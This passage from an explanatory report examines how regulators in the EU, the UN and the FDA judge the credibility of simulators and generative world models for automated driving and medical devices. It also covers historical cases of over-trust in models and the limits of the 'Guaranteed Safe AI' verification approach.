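| UN global technical regulation on automated driving | Adopted in June 2026, not binding by itself | Documented scope, limitations and uncertainty |
| FDA guidance on medical devices | Final since 2023 | Credibility in proportion to risk, for physics-based models |

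The three older UN regulations accept virtual tests only if the manufacturer validates them against physical tests at the same facility, according to *A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception* (2026). The paper's platform puts a real car among simulated road users. Its developers have not yet measured how closely the simulation matches reality and describe that work as ongoing.

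#### The European Union

The EU's rules, available on EUR-Lex, describe the assessment in the most detail. The manufacturer must write a "simulation handbook" that documents its data, assumptions and known limitations. It must store every version of the simulator used for certification and justify how far simulated results may differ from real ones. It must also estimate the uncertainty in the results, distinguishing chance from lack of knowledge as far as possible, and add safety margins that reflect that uncertainty. The assessment sets an "envelope" within which simulated results may support approval. The authority may also run its own physical tests.

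These requirements apply to "any simulation model or virtual toolchain", so they don't exclude generative models. Some are easy for such a model to meet. For example, a simulator that involves chance must be able to repeat a run exactly, which engineers can usually arrange by fixing the random seed. Others are much harder. The manufacturer must choose enough validation scenarios that the simulator "will perform in the same manner in scenarios outside of the validation scope", which is difficult to claim for a type of model that can fail when the background changes colour.

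*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the EU regulation in March 2026 but left the part on credibility unchanged. It added requirements for automated valet parking and, for that use, removed the limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year.

*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) criticises the EU rules for being general and qualitative, and for focusing more on compliance than on scientific rigour. It also finds that all five credibility frameworks it compares, including the EU's, assess models one at a time. A driving test might combine a generated camera feed with separate models of traffic and of the car's brakes. Each could pass its own assessment while the combination fails, for example because the generated video shows a cyclist half a metre from where the traffic model places them.

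#### The new UN rules

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, which require manufacturers to show that virtual test tools meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One of the two legal texts, the UN Regulation, binds the countries that apply it, such as EU members and Japan. The other, a global technical regulation, is a template for other countries, including the United States and China (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). US regulators had asked for public comments on the template in January. A country that decides it can't incorporate such a regulation must notify the forum and give its reasons (NHTSA, *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*, 2026).

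The binding regulation can enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The depositary notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. UN News had expected the rules to enter into force within about a month, which was too early for the binding text.

Regulation 185 requires a safety case, a structured argument that the car is safe, with evidence for each claim. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, an article by the testing software company Foretellix, quotes the main provisions. Manufacturers must define how they measure test coverage of the conditions in which the car will drive, set coverage targets, and include conditions at the edges of that range. Assessors then judge whether virtual, track and road tests together provide enough coverage. Simulation can therefore fill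 a gap in road testing if it is credible for the conditions that the road tests missed.

The draft global regulation doesn't set a minimum level of fidelity for simulations. Elliot London writes in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* that it calls for quality in proportion to risk, and for an explanation of any discrepancy between simulated and real results. London, who works for a simulation supplier, suggests that the drafters avoided a threshold because simulators are so difficult to compare. The law firm Sidley says that authorities may demand demonstrations, audits or further tests if the evidence doesn't convince them.

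A European Commission proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would also let authorities run some of their own confirmatory tests virtually, within the limits of the simulator they use. If an authority used the manufacturer's simulator, an error in it could mislead both. A separate effort to extend virtual testing to other vehicle rules is at an earlier stage. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* reports that after a workshop in May 2026, participants still had to agree on safety margins, levels of credibility and the skills auditors need.

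None of this provides a test specific to generative world models. Oefinger and colleagues note that a 2024 white paper from an IEEE working group mentions such models as an emerging technology but sets no criteria for accepting their results.

#### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is clearer about when a simulated result counts as evidence. Its guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), covers physics-based and other mechanistic models. It does not apply to standalone machine-learning models, according to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*. The guidance builds on an engineering standard, ASME V&V 40, under which the evidence needed to support a model depends on how much a decision relies on the model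 and how much harm a wrong decision could do. A simulation that helps choose between two stent designs before a clinical trial needs less supporting evidence than one that replaces part of the trial.

A manufacturer could therefore use this guidance for a heart model based on equations for blood flow, but not for a network that learned to predict heart function from patient records. Makers of learned models can't get them accepted by this route, though the exclusion doesn't prohibit the models themselves. In January 2025, the FDA published a separate draft guidance for AI models that support decisions about drugs.

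### How people come to trust a simulator too much

Formal limits help only if users respect them. Before the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, engineers used a model called Crater to estimate the damage from a piece of foam that had struck the shuttle during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the foam was hundreds of times larger than the pieces in the model's test data. Crater predicted damage deeper than the heat-resistant tiles were thick, but the engineers discounted this because the model had overestimated damage in the past. Those overestimates were for much smaller debris, so the engineers had no basis for trusting the new prediction or for assuming that it was too pessimistic.

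Generative models add the problem of persuasive images, because a generated video looks like a real event, whereas engineers had to interpret the numbers Crater produced. In Vista's results, the model with the better visual scores produced the commanded manoeuvre in only a third of its clips. A viewer who didn't know the command couldn't notice the error, because a smooth left turn looks just as convincing when the command was to turn right. Reviewers should therefore see the command alongside the video, and preferably a real recording of the same manoeuvre.

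A model can also become less accurate while its users still rely on its earlier record. Google Flu Trends estimated flu levels in the United States from people's searches. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) reported that the estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks from August 2011. Official figures were available about two weeks later, so users could have detected the drift. The National Academies committee recommends that a digital twin report its level of confidence with each prediction, but this helps only if someone keeps checking whether the stated confidence is right.

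Organisations that use the same model share its errors. A sepsis warning system from the medical software company Epic was in use at hundreds of US hospitals when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it independently at one of them. It missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. The system was not a simulator, but a widely used world model could cause similar problems, and people might even mistake its popularity for evidence of quality.

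Suppose two simulators each miss half of all types of dangerous failure. Together they will miss only a quarter of the types if their misses are independent, but half if they miss the same ones, as two adaptations of the same underlying model might. In that case, the second test adds nothing. Many developers adapt an existing video model, such as NVIDIA's Cosmos, because training a large one is expensive. A company that wants an independent check would do better to use a physics simulator or a test track than another adaptation of the same model.

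### Approving an AI system's actions with a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems in high-stakes settings should come with a quantitative safety guarantee. This requires a world model that describes how actions affect the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof. The proof might show that, in the world model, an action can't lead to an unacceptable outcome, or that the probability of one is below a stated limit.

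A proof can cover every movement a world model allows, including some that 10,000 random rollouts might never produce. Suppose a car plans to pass a cyclist with a gap of 2.5 m and will be alongside for 2 s. If the model allows the cyclist to move sideways at up to 1 m/s, the bicycle can get at most 2 m closer, which leaves at least 0.5 m between them. A verifier can therefore prove that no allowed movement leads to contact.

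But the proof is about the model. If a pothole throws the cyclist sideways at 1.5 m/s, the bicycle can move 3 m in the same time, and there may be a collision even though the proof contains no mistake. For a model with probabilities, let *e* be the largest error in its next-step probabilities, measured by total variation as in the simulation lemma. Over *H* steps, the real risk satisfies

$$P_{\text{real}}(\text{harm})\le P_{\text{model}}(\text{harm})+1-(1-e)^H$$

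Suppose the verifier proves that the risk in the model is at most one in a million. If *e* is 0.0001 and the manoeuvre takes 100 steps, the second part of the bound is about 1%, or 10,000 times the proven risk. To make the guarantee meaningful, engineers would have to know that *e* is about one in 100 million, which recordings can't establish for rare events.

Dalrymple and colleagues recognise that the value of a guarantee depends on the world model. Their ranking runs from no explicit model, at the bottom, through trained black-box simulators and then models that experts can inspect, to models with a proven connection to the laws of physics. Most systems now used as world models are black boxes, near the bottom of that ranking.

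Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that the better models can be built for the dangers people worry about most. Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols, so a proof about the physical world is only as good as the match between the symbols and the world. When a threat involves human bodies or societies, the system is too complex to model in enough detail, and nobody could measure its starting state accurately enough. Even an AI system that could prove any true theorem wouldn't remove this obstacle, because it would still lack the necessary knowledge of the world.

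Supporters reply that a safety model doesn't have to be accurate in every detail, because it can deliberately allow for more than could really happen. A model that lets the cyclist move sideways at any speed up to 3 m/s would cover the pothole case. The system can also keep comparing the model with observations and switch to a simple backup action, such as braking, when the two don't match. Engineers can also start with restricted settings whose physics they know well.

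This reply is convincing for some machines, but cautious limits can make a machine less useful. At 3 m/s, the cyclist could move 6 m during the pass, so the car would be safe in this respect, but on an ordinary road the verifier would never let it overtake a bicycle. A tighter limit would make the car more useful, but engineers would need evidence about real cyclists to justify it. Cautious physical limits also help little with a specification such as "do not mislead the user", because there is no agreed set of variables to limit.

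Progress so far is mostly in narrow settings. Oefinger and colleagues describe work by Geng and colleagues (2025) as the closest to their own. Geng's method checks controllers that act on camera images against a deterministic world model, by calculating which states the combined system can reach. The guarantee holds only for that model, which still needs its own validation. In 2024, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency started Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple, to develop the approach. Electricity grids are among the better candidates because their equations are well known and operators already measure them continuously, while a street with a cyclist on it is a much harder case.
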